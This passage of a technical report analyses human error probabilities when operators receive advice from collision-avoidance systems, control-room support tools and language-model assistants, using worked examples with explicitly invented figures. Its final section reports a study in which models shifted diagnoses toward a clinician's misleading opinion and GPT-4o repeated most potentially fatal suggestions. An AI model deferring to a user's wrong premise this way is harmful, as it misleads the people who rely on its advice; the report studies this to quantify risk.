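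Two versions of the model differ in what the pilot does before responding to a changed advisory. In the first, the pilot stops following any advisory, while in the second the pilot may continue to follow the old one. The table shows near collisions per 100,000 simulated encounters for the first version.

| Advisory logic | Pilots with fixed delays | Pilots with variable delays |
|---|---|---|
| New logic designed for fixed delays | 5.8 | 14.0 |
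| New logic designed for variable delays | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 |

Designing for variable delays halved the number of near collisions when pilots did not respond on schedule, and made almost no difference when they did. The new logic also estimates from the aircraft's vertical speed whether the pilot is responding, and factors that estimate into its choice of the next advisory. Katz and colleagues confirm that ACAS X uses the same type of probability distribution for pilot delay.

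But this distribution assumes that every pilot will respond if the advisory lasts long enough. It predicts that about half of the pilots who have done nothing after eight seconds will start to respond within the next four. In the European data, only one of 41 such pilots had moved in the right direction by twelve seconds. An analyst should therefore add a separate probability that the pilot never responds.

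### From compliance to collision risk

Suppose that the risk ratio is 0.05 when pilots comply and 1 when they ignore the advisory. If 80% comply, the overall ratio is

0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.24

Pilots who ignore the advisory account for 0.20 of the ratio of 0.24. A perfect algorithm would therefore reduce the ratio only to 0.20, while raising compliance to 90% would reduce it to 0.145.

The calculation leaves out pilots who manoeuvre the wrong way. If 5% of pilots do this and triple their risk, while 15% do nothing, the ratio rises to 0.34:

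0.80 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.34

The factor of three is invented, but the European data suggest that the danger is real. In close encounters with a descend advisory, the two aircraft that the strict method scored as moving the wrong way passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of 60 feet, compared with 407 feet for the four that followed the advisory.

The calculation also assumes that pilots are equally likely to comply in every encounter. Suppose a quarter of encounters require the pilot to reverse direction, and these carry half of the collision risk. If 50% of pilots comply in these encounters and 90% in the rest, average compliance is still 80%, but compliance weighted by risk is 70%, which raises the ratio from 0.24 to 0.335. In Londner and Moss's simulations, a fixed average response rate similarly underestimated collision risk. Their simulated pilots could not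 see other aircraft. If real pilots ignore advisories mostly when they can see that there is no danger, a fixed rate could instead overestimate the risk.

When both aircraft have TCAS, the result depends on two crews. If each has an 80% chance of complying and they decide independently, both comply in 64% of encounters, one in 32% and neither in 4%. With the reductions reported by Katz and colleagues, the ratio is

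0.64/62 + 0.32/8 + 0.04 = 0.09

This assumes that an aircraft whose crew ignores the advisory is no more dangerous than one without TCAS.

The collision over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002 shows why that assumption can fail. An air traffic controller told the crew of a Tupolev passenger jet to descend, but their TCAS advised them to climb. They followed the controller. The crew of a Boeing 757 cargo jet followed their own TCAS advisory, which was to descend. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board both died. The TCAS units had assigned opposite directions, so when the Tupolev crew did the opposite of their advisory, both aircraft descended.

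A single rate for non-compliance also does not show why the crew did not comply. The Tupolev's crew had conflicting instructions from two advisers, which is most likely to happen when aircraft are already dangerously close. EUROCONTROL (2002), the European air traffic management organisation, described another case in which a controller, busy with a different traffic conflict, was late in instructing a Boeing 737 to descend. Seconds later, TCAS advised the aircraft approaching it head-on to descend as well. The controller's lateness increased the danger and also led to an instruction that contradicted the 737's advisory, so an analyst should not treat the danger and the chance of non-compliance as independent.

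Procedures now give an RA priority over a controller's instruction. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, TCAS version 7.1 is also better at reversing an advisory when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. An analyst would need response data collected after these changes to estimate how often crews still do the opposite of an advisory.

### Why other advisers are harder to model

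Analysts can classify pilots' responses because there are few possibilities. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 advisories, all concerning vertical speed, so a few radar readings show whether a response was adequate, weak, absent or opposite. An operator who receives a written answer from a language model, however, could follow part of it, combine it with another plan or ask a further question. The analyst would first have to decide which of these responses count as following the advice.

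Aviation also has automatic records of the advice, the pilot's response and how close the aircraft came to each other. The US monitoring system used by Londner and Moss has recorded more than 700,000 encounters with advisories since 2008. By contrast, a nuclear plant may go years without needing its adviser in an emergency, and in breast screening the outcome of a rejected alert may remain unknown.

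Because the collision-avoidance algorithm is fixed, analysts can test it on millions of encounters and use the results until the next version. Many AI advisers change more often, and some can give different answers to the same question. To test one the same way, an analyst would also need an equivalent of the encounter model, such as a realistic set of plant faults or patients, with the frequency of each type.

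Even for TCAS, the response data come almost entirely from encounters that would have ended safely without it. Londner and Moss note that their radar records contain too few encounters in which TCAS was needed for safety to measure the system's safety benefit. Analysts can simulate millions of near collisions, but they have to assume that pilots would respond to them much as they do to routine advisories.

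## Analysing operator support systems in digital control rooms

Unlike a pilot, who gets one short instruction from a collision-avoidance system, an operator in a digital control room may get help from several systems at once, and these can make different errors.

### What the support systems do

Computerised procedures show the steps on a screen, keep track of the operator's place and often display the readings each step refers to. Alarm filters hide or rank alarms that follow from an earlier one. Diagnostic aids compare the readings with the patterns that known faults produce and name a likely cause. An operator support system combines some of these functions and may also recommend an action.

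Each function needs its own q and a, because a filter that hides an important alarm can cause omission errors, while a wrong diagnosis can cause commission errors.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, describe a prototype for a simulated formaldehyde plant. Its main component is an influence diagram, a model that links faults, readings and possible actions. The software uses the readings to calculate how probable each fault is, and then scores each action:

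Expected utility of an action = Σ U(action, fault) × P(fault | readings)

U is the value of taking a given action when a given fault is present. The operator sees the procedure steps that fit the diagnosis. If a step calls for a controller setting, a second component trained by trial and error proposes an exact number. The operator sees this number only if it falls within the influence diagram's range. This check can catch a bad number but not a wrong diagnosis, because the diagnosis determines which version of the second component runs.

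A system like this can work as designed and still recommend the wrong action. Suppose that success is worth the same with either action in the invented control room, and that the readings make it 80% likely that restarting the pump will work. The system recommends restarting the pump and is wrong in one in five such cases. An adviser's overall q of 5% may therefore be an average of many near-certain recommendations and a few that are little better than guesses.

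### What experiments with support systems have measured

Abbas and colleagues tested the prototype on 47 chemical engineering students, although the group sizes they give, 23 and 25, add up to 48. Both groups had on-screen procedures, and one also had the AI's recommendations. The students handled failures of a tank's pressure control, its nitrogen supply and a temperature control. The temperature control failure set off a flood of alarms.

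Students with the AI reacted and recovered faster than those without it, kept closer to the prescribed control settings and reported a lower workload. But the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. The students with the AI also scored lower on situational awareness, although the paper's abstract reports an increase. When there were more alarms, their accuracy fell and their workload rose.

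A human failure event concerns the effect on the plant, so better control settings are weak evidence of a lower error probability when the consequences are similar. The experiment also can't provide a value for a, because Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as optimal throughout, but it is more useful for estimating how long operators take when the advice is right.

They also summarise a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event at a nuclear plant. Errors and decision time both fell by 25%. If that system was always right, the same reduction in errors in the invented control room would be from u = 0.05 to b = 0.0375. With a = 0.30, the adviser's break-even error rate would be 0.0125/0.2625, or 4.8%. An adviser that is wrong 5% of the time would then cause slightly more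 errors than it prevented.

Operators can also make mistakes when the guidance is right but doesn't match the display. *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who took the symbol "O" on a valve display to mean closed when it meant open, and so carried out the wrong step. An operator who receives a correct AI recommendation could misread the display in the same way, and that error belongs in b.

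Xiao and colleagues classified 59 reported events at Chinese nuclear plants. Of the 22 events with an interface problem, 19 (86%) also involved a procedural problem, compared with 27 of the 37 others (73%). The odds ratio is 2.35, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The data leave out the occasions when operators coped with a confusing display, so we cannot calculate a human error probability (HEP) from them.

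In a follow-up test, six graduate students made 22 errors in 518 checks of plant parameters, or 4.2%. Six of the errors were confusions, mostly between similar names or codes. All five scenarios contained deliberate traps of this kind, so the test does not show how much the traps raised the error rate. Existing methods rate interface and procedure separately, so Xiao and colleagues propose treating a mismatch between them as one combined factor. Their data support looking for such mismatches but do not provide a multiplier.

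### IDHEAS-ECA and where wrong advice enters

None of these experiments measured a, so an analyst still needs a method to estimate it. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) covers both digital and conventional control rooms. The analyst first writes a narrative and timeline of the scenario, then defines the human failure event and identifies the critical tasks, those whose failure would cause that event.

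The method divides the mental work in a critical task into five macrocognitive functions, and the failure of each function is a cognitive failure mode. The analyst estimates the probability of each relevant mode from 20 performance-influencing factors and combines them:

Pc = 1 − Π(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of one failure mode, and Pc is the probability of a cognitive failure when there is enough time. The table applies this to the control room, using invented probabilities chosen so that the totals match the original u, b and a.

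| Function | In the control room | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice the water level and the pump's state | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Understanding | Work out the fault | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| Decisionmaking | Choose the pump or the tank | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.075 |
| Action execution | Carry out the choice | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Interteam coordination | Not needed unless field staff must help | – | – | – |
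| Pc | | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.300 |

Wrong advice can affect the first three functions. The operator may stop looking at the gauges, accept a false diagnosis, or doubt the diagnosis and still choose the recommended action. Wrong advice doesn't affect execution, because an operator can line up the wrong water source and still carry out every step correctly. An analyst who assumed that wrong advice harms only understanding would get a = 0.22 instead of 0.30.

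The analyst must also decide which factor represents the wrong recommendation. "Information availability and reliability" seems the closest, but the NRC describes it mainly in terms of cues and instrument readings. The procedures factor covers incorrect guidance, and the interface factor covers displays that become unreliable. The choice affects the calculation because information reliability sets a base probability, while the other two factors multiply it. Using more than one of these factors for the same recommendation would double-count its effect.

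The final step adds the chance of running out of time, Pt:

HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Suppose every operator completes the ten-minute instrument check described earlier, and so needs 16 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of three minutes. With 20 minutes available, Pt is about 9%. Even if the check exposes every wrong recommendation, so that Pc is always 0.02, the HEP is 1 − 0.98 × 0.91, or about 11%, which is more than twice the 5% without an adviser.

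If live gauges beside the recommendation cut the check to three minutes, the average time falls to nine minutes. With the same standard deviation, Pt falls almost to zero and the HEP is 2%. The calculation also shows that the original example's b of 0.02 is possible only if most operators cut the ten-minute check short, which would help to explain why 30% of them err when the advice is wrong.

### ATHEANA's error-forcing contexts

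A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA), which the NRC developed in the 1990s, starts from the situations in which a competent crew would be likely to go wrong. An error-forcing context is a combination of plant conditions and performance-shaping factors that makes an unsafe action likely. The analyst searches for such contexts, estimates how often each occurs, and multiplies by the chance of error within it:

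P(error) = Σ P(context) × P(unsafe action | context)

With wrong advice as the context, this is the term q × a in the event tree. ATHEANA's contribution is to make the analyst look for different kinds of wrong advice. Take the earlier case of a shared sensor that fails in 1% of events and always misleads both the adviser and the operator. In another 4% the adviser is wrong but the gauges are right, and the operator errs one time in eight. The joint failure probability is

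0.01 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.125 = 0.015

This equals the original q × a, but two-thirds of it now comes from the sensor. Training operators to check the gauges could not remove that part.

The analysis still needs a source for its probabilities, and Xiao and colleagues point out that ATHEANA and other methods of its generation depend heavily on expert judgement.

### Phoenix

Phoenix uses three linked models. A crew response tree maps the points where the crew can succeed or fail. Fault trees connect each failure to crew failure modes. A Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with probabilities attached, estimates how likely each mode is under the accident's conditions.

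Jafarli and Al-Douri illustrate the steps with the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*. A faulty sensor caused automatic software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Their tree has five tasks from the pilots' checklist: hold the control column, disengage the autopilot, disengage the autothrottle, switch off the electric trim, and trim by hand. They link failures in these tasks to seven failure modes. For holding the column, high stress and poor attention raise the probability of "incorrect operation" from 0.00029 to 0.0008.

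The software acted on the aircraft directly and gave the pilots no recommendation, so these figures cannot be used for a system that advises operators. Jafarli and Al-Douri leave failure modes for AI systems to future work.

An analyst could add a branch to a control-room tree for whether the advice is right or wrong. The failure modes in the Phoenix method then help to explain why an operator follows a wrong recommendation. In *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, Levine (2025) includes "data not obtained", "data discounted" and "state misdiagnosed" among these modes, and bias among the mechanisms behind them. She draws her probabilities from simulator records, expert knowledge and published research.

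Suppose that after wrong advice 15% of operators never look at the relevant gauge. Of those who look, 10% dismiss the reading, and 8.5% of the rest misdiagnose the fault anyway:

a = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.085 = 0.30

A display that made everyone look at the gauge would lower a to 0.18, not 0.15, because some of the operators it prompted to look would dismiss or misread what they saw. The overall probability of error would fall from 0.034 to 0.028.

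Jafarli and Al-Douri add the probabilities when any one of several failures is enough. This is accurate for values near 0.0008, but adding the three rates here would give a = 0.335, which is too high because it counts some operators more than once. The formula for Pc in IDHEAS-ECA avoids this error.

### EMBRACE

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute developed EMBRACE, which has the most direct link to recorded crew performance. As Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis*, explain, the analyst breaks a procedure into small steps of 22 types. Each type has an error probability from HuREX, a database of crews in full-scale simulators. One way to list the steps for the control room is:

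| Step | Error probability |
|---|---|
| Verify the alarm | 0.00011 |
| Verify the pump's state | 0.00011 |
| Evaluate the trend in water level | 0.00031 |
| Diagnose the fault | 0.00216 |
| Transfer to the procedure for the chosen action | 0.00562 |
| Operate a simple control | 0.00184 |
| Total | 0.0101 |

Medium stress multiplies the total by 2.5, giving 0.025. EMBRACE would reduce this for a crew whose members check one another, but the hypothetical operator works alone.

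The factor closest to an adviser is the support function of computer-based procedures, which has a weight of 2 for steps that lead to a change of procedure and 3 for steps that operate equipment. If the analyst applies these weights to wrong advice and multiplies them by the weight for stress, a is only 0.055, whereas the experiments on automation bias suggested 0.20 to 0.67. None of the listed weights is below 1, so right advice does not reduce b, which stays at 0.025.

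An adviser can earn credit in the time calculation, however:

Pt = 1 − Φ[ln(Ta/Tr)/0.3403]

Ta is the time available, Tr the time required, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The constant comes from Korean crews' response times. An operator who follows the recommendation at once needs six minutes, which gives Pt = 0.0002. One who first makes the three-minute check needs nine minutes, which gives Pt = 0.0095. EMBRACE adds Pt to the cognitive part of the human error probability, so the total is 0.026 for the operator who follows at once and 0.035 for the one who checks.

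But the first operator always fails when the advice is wrong, so that operator's true failure probability is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.026, or about 0.075. The second operator's failure probability is still 0.035 if the check catches every wrong recommendation. An analyst who used EMBRACE without a separate branch for wrong advice would therefore rank the two operators in the wrong order.

The method's uncertainty range would not reveal the mistake. For an HEP between 0.01 and 0.03, Kim and colleagues give an error factor of 4, so an HEP of 0.026 has a range of about 0.006 to 0.10. That range reflects uncertainty about the listed steps, which do not include believing a false recommendation.

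EMBRACE also has a formula for dependence between two human failures. It adds as much as 0.5 to the second HEP if both tasks rely on the same cue, but only if the same crew performs both. The analyst would have to decide whether an adviser and an operator who share a gauge count as one crew. With u = 0.05 and no other dependence, a would be 0.55 if they counted as one crew and 0.05 if they did not.

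### Whether the newer methods separate right from wrong advice

IDHEAS-ECA, ATHEANA and Phoenix describe the problem better than the older methods. Two analysts using SPAR-H could disagree about whether wrong advice made the interface "poor" or "misleading", and no observation would settle it. If they used Phoenix, their disagreement would be about whether operators fail to look at a gauge or look at it and dismiss the reading, which an instructor could investigate in a simulator.

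The error probabilities have improved less. EMBRACE takes its probabilities from recorded crews, but they cover steps in procedures rather than decisions about whether to believe a recommendation. IDHEAS-ECA also draws on human-error data, but an analyst who applies its values for unreliable information to a wrong recommendation has to argue that the recommendation misleads people as much as a wrong instrument does. As with SPAR-H, working gauges are a reason to expect a smaller effect, but a recommendation also specifies an action, which may make the effect larger. The NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (2021), the parent method of IDHEAS-ECA, lists errors of commission among the areas that need further research.

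The Italian and Irish experiment with the formaldehyde plant came close to providing some of the missing data. The students wore eye-tracking glasses, and those who had the AI looked more at its suggestions than at the on-screen procedures. If some suggestions had been wrong, the recordings could have shown how many students never looked at the display that contradicted the AI, and how many looked at it but still followed the AI.

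## Simulating trust in advice over time

The methods described so far give the operator a single value of a, but operators tend to check less after a run of correct recommendations and more after a mistake. A fixed HEP can describe the average over such a history, but it cannot show whether the adviser's next mistake comes after a long run of correct recommendations or soon after another mistake.

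### An operator whose trust changes

Suppose the control-room operator's trust in the adviser, T, lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. Each correct recommendation closes a tenth of the gap to 1, and each wrong one removes 30% of the trust:

After correct advice: new T = T + 0.1(1 − T)

After wrong advice: new T = 0.7T

After 20 correct recommendations, T is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.94. An error on the 21st lowers it to 0.66, and it takes another 17 correct recommendations to bring it back to 0.94.

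The analyst also needs a rule that turns trust into error probabilities. Suppose an operator with no trust ignores the advice, so that a and b both equal u. As trust grows, wrong advice misleads more operators who would otherwise have been right, and right advice prevents more errors:

a = u + 0.5T(1 − u)

b = u(1 − T)

The 0.5 is invented, like the rest of the example. With u and q both at 0.05, the results are:

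| Point in the history | T | a | b | P(error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recommendation | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| After 20 correct ones | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| After an error on the 21st | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.017 | 0.034 |

The operator becomes much more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, but the overall probability of error falls. Under these rules, more trust reduces errors as long as the adviser is wrong less than about 9.5% of the time.

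If the adviser's mistakes occur at random, the long-run average of a, which is 0.46 here, gives the right accident frequency. The figure of 0.29 from a trial with new users would be too low. The long-run average does not work when mistakes come in clusters. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the 21st and 22nd recommendations both wrong. The operator errs both times with probability 0.50 × 0.36 = 0.18 if the first mistake is discovered before the second recommendation, and about 0.25 if it is not.

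### One cycle of a dynamic simulation

A static analysis fixes the conditions and then calculates the HEP. In a dynamic simulation, the plant, the operator and the clock advance together, so a slow decision changes the plant, and the changed plant affects the next decision. For the control room, one cycle could run as follows:

1. The plant model moves forward 30 seconds and calculates the new water level.
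2. The program updates the gauges, the alarms and the adviser's recommendation.
3. The virtual operator reads them and chooses the next step, such as checking the pump or following the advice.
4. The program draws a duration and a success or failure for that step from probability distributions that depend on the operator's current state.
5. The program passes any completed action to the plant model and updates the operator's stress, workload and, if the model includes it, trust.

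The cycle repeats until the operator restores cooling or the 20 minutes run out. The analyst simulates the event thousands of times, and the HEP is the share of runs that end in failure. If the model's true HEP were 0.034, 10,000 runs would usually give a figure between 0.030 and 0.038. That range covers only sampling error, and more runs would not reveal a mistake in the rule for trust.

Trust also changes over periods longer than a single event. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) separates influences that act within seconds or minutes, such as the risk of the moment, from experience with a system over hours or days and from attitudes that form over years. A simulated accident lasting 20 minutes covers only the short-term influences. The analyst would therefore have to run the trust equation over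 the adviser's past recommendations and start each simulated accident with the resulting value of T.

### What the existing tools represent

Skogstad and colleagues suggest that the arrival of AI may be a good time to move from static to dynamic HRA. One of the studies they cite, by Li and Mosleh, simulates how a nuclear operator reasons during an accident. The study is part of the work on ADS-IDAC, which links an accident simulator to a model of how crew members gather information, make decisions and act. The simulation branches whenever the crew or equipment could behave in more than one way, which produces a tree of accident sequences, each with a timeline and a probability.

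Idaho National Laboratory's HUNTER has a simpler virtual operator that works through the plant's procedures. Boring, Ulrich and colleagues explain in *The HUNTER Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis Tool* that the first version used a form of SPAR-H that recalculates performance-shaping factors during the run, and had a link to a model of the plant's heat and water flows. Task times came from GOMS-HRA, which breaks procedure steps into basic tasks. *An Investigation of Time Distributions for Task Primitives* describes GOMS-HRA as a source of both times and error probabilities for HUNTER. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Reliability Analysis*, the outputs include the human error probability, the time spent on each task and the operator's decisions.

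EMRALD, from the same laboratory, represents equipment and people as sets of states, with events that move them between those states. A pump might go from "standby" to "running" or "failed". Repeated runs show how often and when the plant reaches each end state. HUNTER's developers have combined HUNTER with EMRALD to model a loss of feedwater.

HUNTER's SPAR-H factors do not include trust in advice as a standard variable, and EMRALD includes it only if the analyst defines it. ADS-IDAC models the operator's mind in the most detail of the three, but its developers designed it for crews who work from instruments and procedures, so an analyst would probably have to add trust in a separate adviser.

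HUNTER would most naturally model trust as a variable that affects whether the operator spends ten minutes checking a recommendation. This single variable would then change both the chance of accepting wrong advice and the chance of running out of time, which static methods estimate separately.

### Equations for trust

Researchers in human-automation interaction have written equations that could supply the missing variable. Lee and Moray published the first influential one in 1992, after an experiment with a simulated juice pasteurisation plant. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials, and a pump failed in two of them. In the notation of Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, the model is

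T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + noise

P is the plant's performance and F records whether a fault occurred. A₁ and A₂ set how strongly P and F affect trust, and the φ terms carry over effects from the previous trial. The equation requires plant-specific measures of performance and faults, and it can produce trust values outside the rating scale.

Gao and Lee's later model moves trust part of the way towards the operator's current belief about what the automation can do:

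T(n) = (1 − k)T(n−1) + kC(n) + noise

C is that belief and k is the speed of adjustment. The invented operator follows the same equation without the noise, with C = 1 and k = 0.1 after correct advice, and C = 0 and k = 0.3 after wrong advice. Gao and Lee added a matching equation for self-confidence. The operator in their model prefers the automation when trust exceeds self-confidence, so two operators with the same trust but different self-confidence may behave differently. They acknowledged that the model needed testing on a wider range of data.

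OPTIMo, a robotics model by Xu and Dudek, treats trust as a hidden variable and infers it partly from how often a person takes over from a robot. This approach would suit a control room that records when operators override the AI adviser, because nobody would have to interrupt them with a questionnaire.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a Beta distribution, which describes an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1. The predicted trust is its mean:

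T = α/(α + β)

In Guo and Yang's model, each success adds a fixed amount wˢ to α, and each failure adds wᶠ to β. They tested the model on 39 people who completed 100 trials with drones that flagged possible threats. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. The comparison was somewhat unfair to OPTIMo, which was designed to use human interventions, because Guo and Yang gave every model only the drones' record of successes and failures. Their own model also received a new trust rating every ten trials, and its error rose to 0.085 when it received one every 25 trials.

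The Beta model and the invented rule give different results for experienced users. If α and β both start at 5, with wˢ = 1 and wᶠ = 3, the Beta model puts trust at 0.976 after 200 correct recommendations. One error lowers it only to 0.962, because a single failure has little weight against a long record. Under the invented rule, the same error would lower trust from almost 1 to 0.70. With the earlier conversion, *a* after the error would be 0.51 under the Beta model and 0.38 under the invented rule. A plant that expected one well-publicised mistake to make its operators careful again would be relying on the invented rule. Guo and Yang's data cannot show which model is right for a control room, because their participants completed all 100 trials in about an hour.

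The equation also doesn't fit everyone. Guo and Yang found some people whose trust swung widely and others who hardly trusted the drones, whatever the drones did. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) also reports three types of user in an experiment with an automated threat detector. Averaging a crew's trust could hide one operator who accepts nearly all the AI's advice and another who ignores it.

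### Comparing the example with measured trust

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 people to pick which of two pictures they had seen before. Each person chose alone, saw a computer's suggestion, chose again and learned whether the final answer was right. Over 40 trials, correct suggestions raised trust by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points out of 100, and wrong ones lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

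The error in the invented example costs 28 points, far more than this. A first error after a long run of successes may well cost more than one of many, and earlier experiments with only one or two failures did find sharp drops. But trust at the end of the 40 trials also suggests that the invented penalty is too large. If r is the share of recommendations that are correct, the invented rule gives a long-run average of

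T = 0.1r / [0.1r + 0.3(1 − r)]

| Computer correct | Average trust after 40 trials | Invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.75 |

If the gain from correct advice stays the same, a loss of 14% to 20% per error would fit these averages better than 30%. The operator's a after the error would then be 0.41 to 0.43 rather than 0.36.

When people began with the right answer, wrong advice also lowered their trust in the computer more if they gave up that answer (5.0 points) than if they kept it (3.7 points). An operator who catches the adviser's mistake may therefore lose less trust than one who is misled by it. The participants received feedback after every trial, but a plant operator who follows wrong advice and sees no harm may count it as a success. Trust would then rise when the equation predicts a fall.

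The largest gap is the link between trust and error. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that trust and reliance generally rise together, but that the strength of the relationship varies widely. In Yang and colleagues' picture experiment, at least 63 of the 75 participants gave up a right answer after wrong advice at some point. The paper reports how many people did this but not how many trials it happened in, so the results do not give a rate per trial or show how that rate changed with trust.

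Boring, Lew and colleagues (2024), in *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER 3.0) User Guide*, connect HUNTER's virtual operator to Rancor, a simplified plant simulator. Researchers have used Rancor in many studies of human performance, so virtual and real operators can be compared on the same scenarios. In their example, a plant startup, they vary experience and time pressure and record how many runs finish and at which steps the others stop. They call this version a mature proof of concept and plan to connect later versions to full training simulators. Such comparisons can test how well HUNTER predicts the performance of people who follow procedures, but a test of trust would also need scenarios with an adviser that is sometimes wrong.

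### Crews made of language models

*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to play the operators. Three copies of DeepSeek-V3.2 take the roles of a senior, a middle-ranking and a junior crew member. Each has a written description of its knowledge, duties, rank and typical behaviour under stress. In every round, the program provides an update on what has happened in the plant, and the three speak in order of rank after reading the conversation so far.

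Another copy of the model reads the finished transcript and scores the crew on five measures:

- the delay before anyone identified the right action
- the share of procedural decisions that were wrong
- how far the crew suppressed doubts
- whether pressure passed down the ranks
- how firmly the crew held to a wrong diagnosis

Xiao and colleagues had the simulated crews re-enact the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. A run passed if it met all the criteria the researchers had drawn from the historical record for that accident. At Three Mile Island, for example, the delay had to be between 100 and 170 minutes.

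| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 30 | 20 |
| Runs with complete scores | 23 | 19 |
| Passes | 10 | 10 |
| Pass rate among complete runs | 43.5% | 52.6% |

Counting the runs without complete scores as failures would lower the pass rates to 33% and 50%. Every fully scored run that failed did so on the share of wrong procedural decisions, a measure on which scores ranged from 0 to 100%. Xiao and colleagues attribute these failures to the scoring, because the other measures hardly differed between runs that passed and runs that failed. They regard the pass rates as lower bounds on the simulation's realism.

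But another explanation for the steadiness of the other measures is that a hidden moderator, also a language model, reviewed each round and sent private corrections to any crew member who departed from the historical course. In pilot runs without the moderator, the simulated crews found the right diagnosis much earlier than the real crews had. The average delay of 134.8 minutes in the passing Three Mile Island runs, compared with 138 in the real accident, is therefore partly due to the moderator. The plant events also followed the historical timeline whatever the crew decided, so no crew could have prevented the accident.

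The role descriptions favored the same result, since they covered deference to rank and commitment to an existing diagnosis. All 42 complete runs scored 100% for suppressed doubts. DeepSeek's training data probably also included accounts of both accidents, and the simulated operators represented named members of the real crews.

The re-enactments show that language models, with supervision, can sustain a recognisable version of a crew's failure over many rounds. The simulated Three Mile Island crews held firmly to a wrong diagnosis, while the simulated Chernobyl crews mostly gave way to authority. An analyst could use such transcripts to look for ways a crew might go wrong.

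However, two known accidents cannot validate an HEP, because both real crews failed and a simulator whose crews always fail could pass the test. Checking a failure probability also requires data on crews who faced similar situations and succeeded. The 43.5% is the share of scored runs that resembled the accident, not the probability that a crew would cause one.

The simulated control rooms had no adviser, and none of the five measures is trust in advice. A researcher could add an adviser that is sometimes wrong, but would first have to switch off the moderator. The moderator is partly there to correct crew members who abandon a wrong diagnosis too soon, so it would also correct those who recognize bad advice. A fairer test would use the unmoderated crews to predict the value of a for real operators on their first recommendation, after 20 correct recommendations, and after an error. The researcher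 would make these predictions before the real operators enter the simulator.

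## Analysing the use of language-model assistants

TEAM-SimHRA used language models in place of operators, but they can also advise real operators. Suppose the invented plant replaces its adviser with an assistant that answers typed questions in sentences. When the operator asks how to restore cooling, the assistant names an action, explains its diagnosis and lists the steps. The event tree still begins by dividing advice into right and wrong, but an answer with several parts may not fit either branch.

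### Deciding whether an answer is wrong

A language model can list several diagnoses in order of likelihood or attach a false detail to the right action, whereas an alarm only sounds or stays silent and a classifier picks one label from a fixed list. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, most of them at several reasoning settings, on 61 published hospital cases. With little or no reasoning, GPT-5 (released in August 2025) listed the right diagnosis in about 76% of runs but ranked it first in only 44%. Its q is therefore 0.24 for a doctor who considers the whole list and 0.56 for one who acts on the first diagnosis.

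To classify a false statement, the analyst can ask what would happen if the operator acted on it. A wrong date for the pump's last overhaul does no harm, but a wrong valve number could delay the operator by several minutes even though the recommended action is right. Answers that recommend the right action but contain a harmful error therefore need their own branch, which the table includes with invented values.

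| Answer | Probability | Operator errs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, no harmful detail | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.017 |
| Right action, harmful detail | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Wrong action | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| Total | | | 0.044 |

With only two branches, the analyst would have to count the middle row as right, which gives a total failure probability of 0.034, or as wrong, which gives 0.062. The operator's failure probability without advice is 0.05, so that choice alone would decide whether the assistant seems worth installing.

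### When the operator's question leads the assistant

A fixed alarm depends only on the condition of the plant, but a language model's answer also depends on how the operator words the question. For the same fault, an operator who asks "Which action will restore cooling?" may get a different answer from one who asks "It's the pump, isn't it?"

Lopez and colleagues tested this by adding a simulated clinician's opinion to each case. When the opinion left out the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o (May 2024), while Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) hardly changed. When an expert opinion contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often, though some of that gain may come from the models repeating the opinion. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the misleading clinician's suggestions that reviewers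 rated as potentially fatal. No doctor acted on these answers, so the experiment shows an effect on q but does not measure a.

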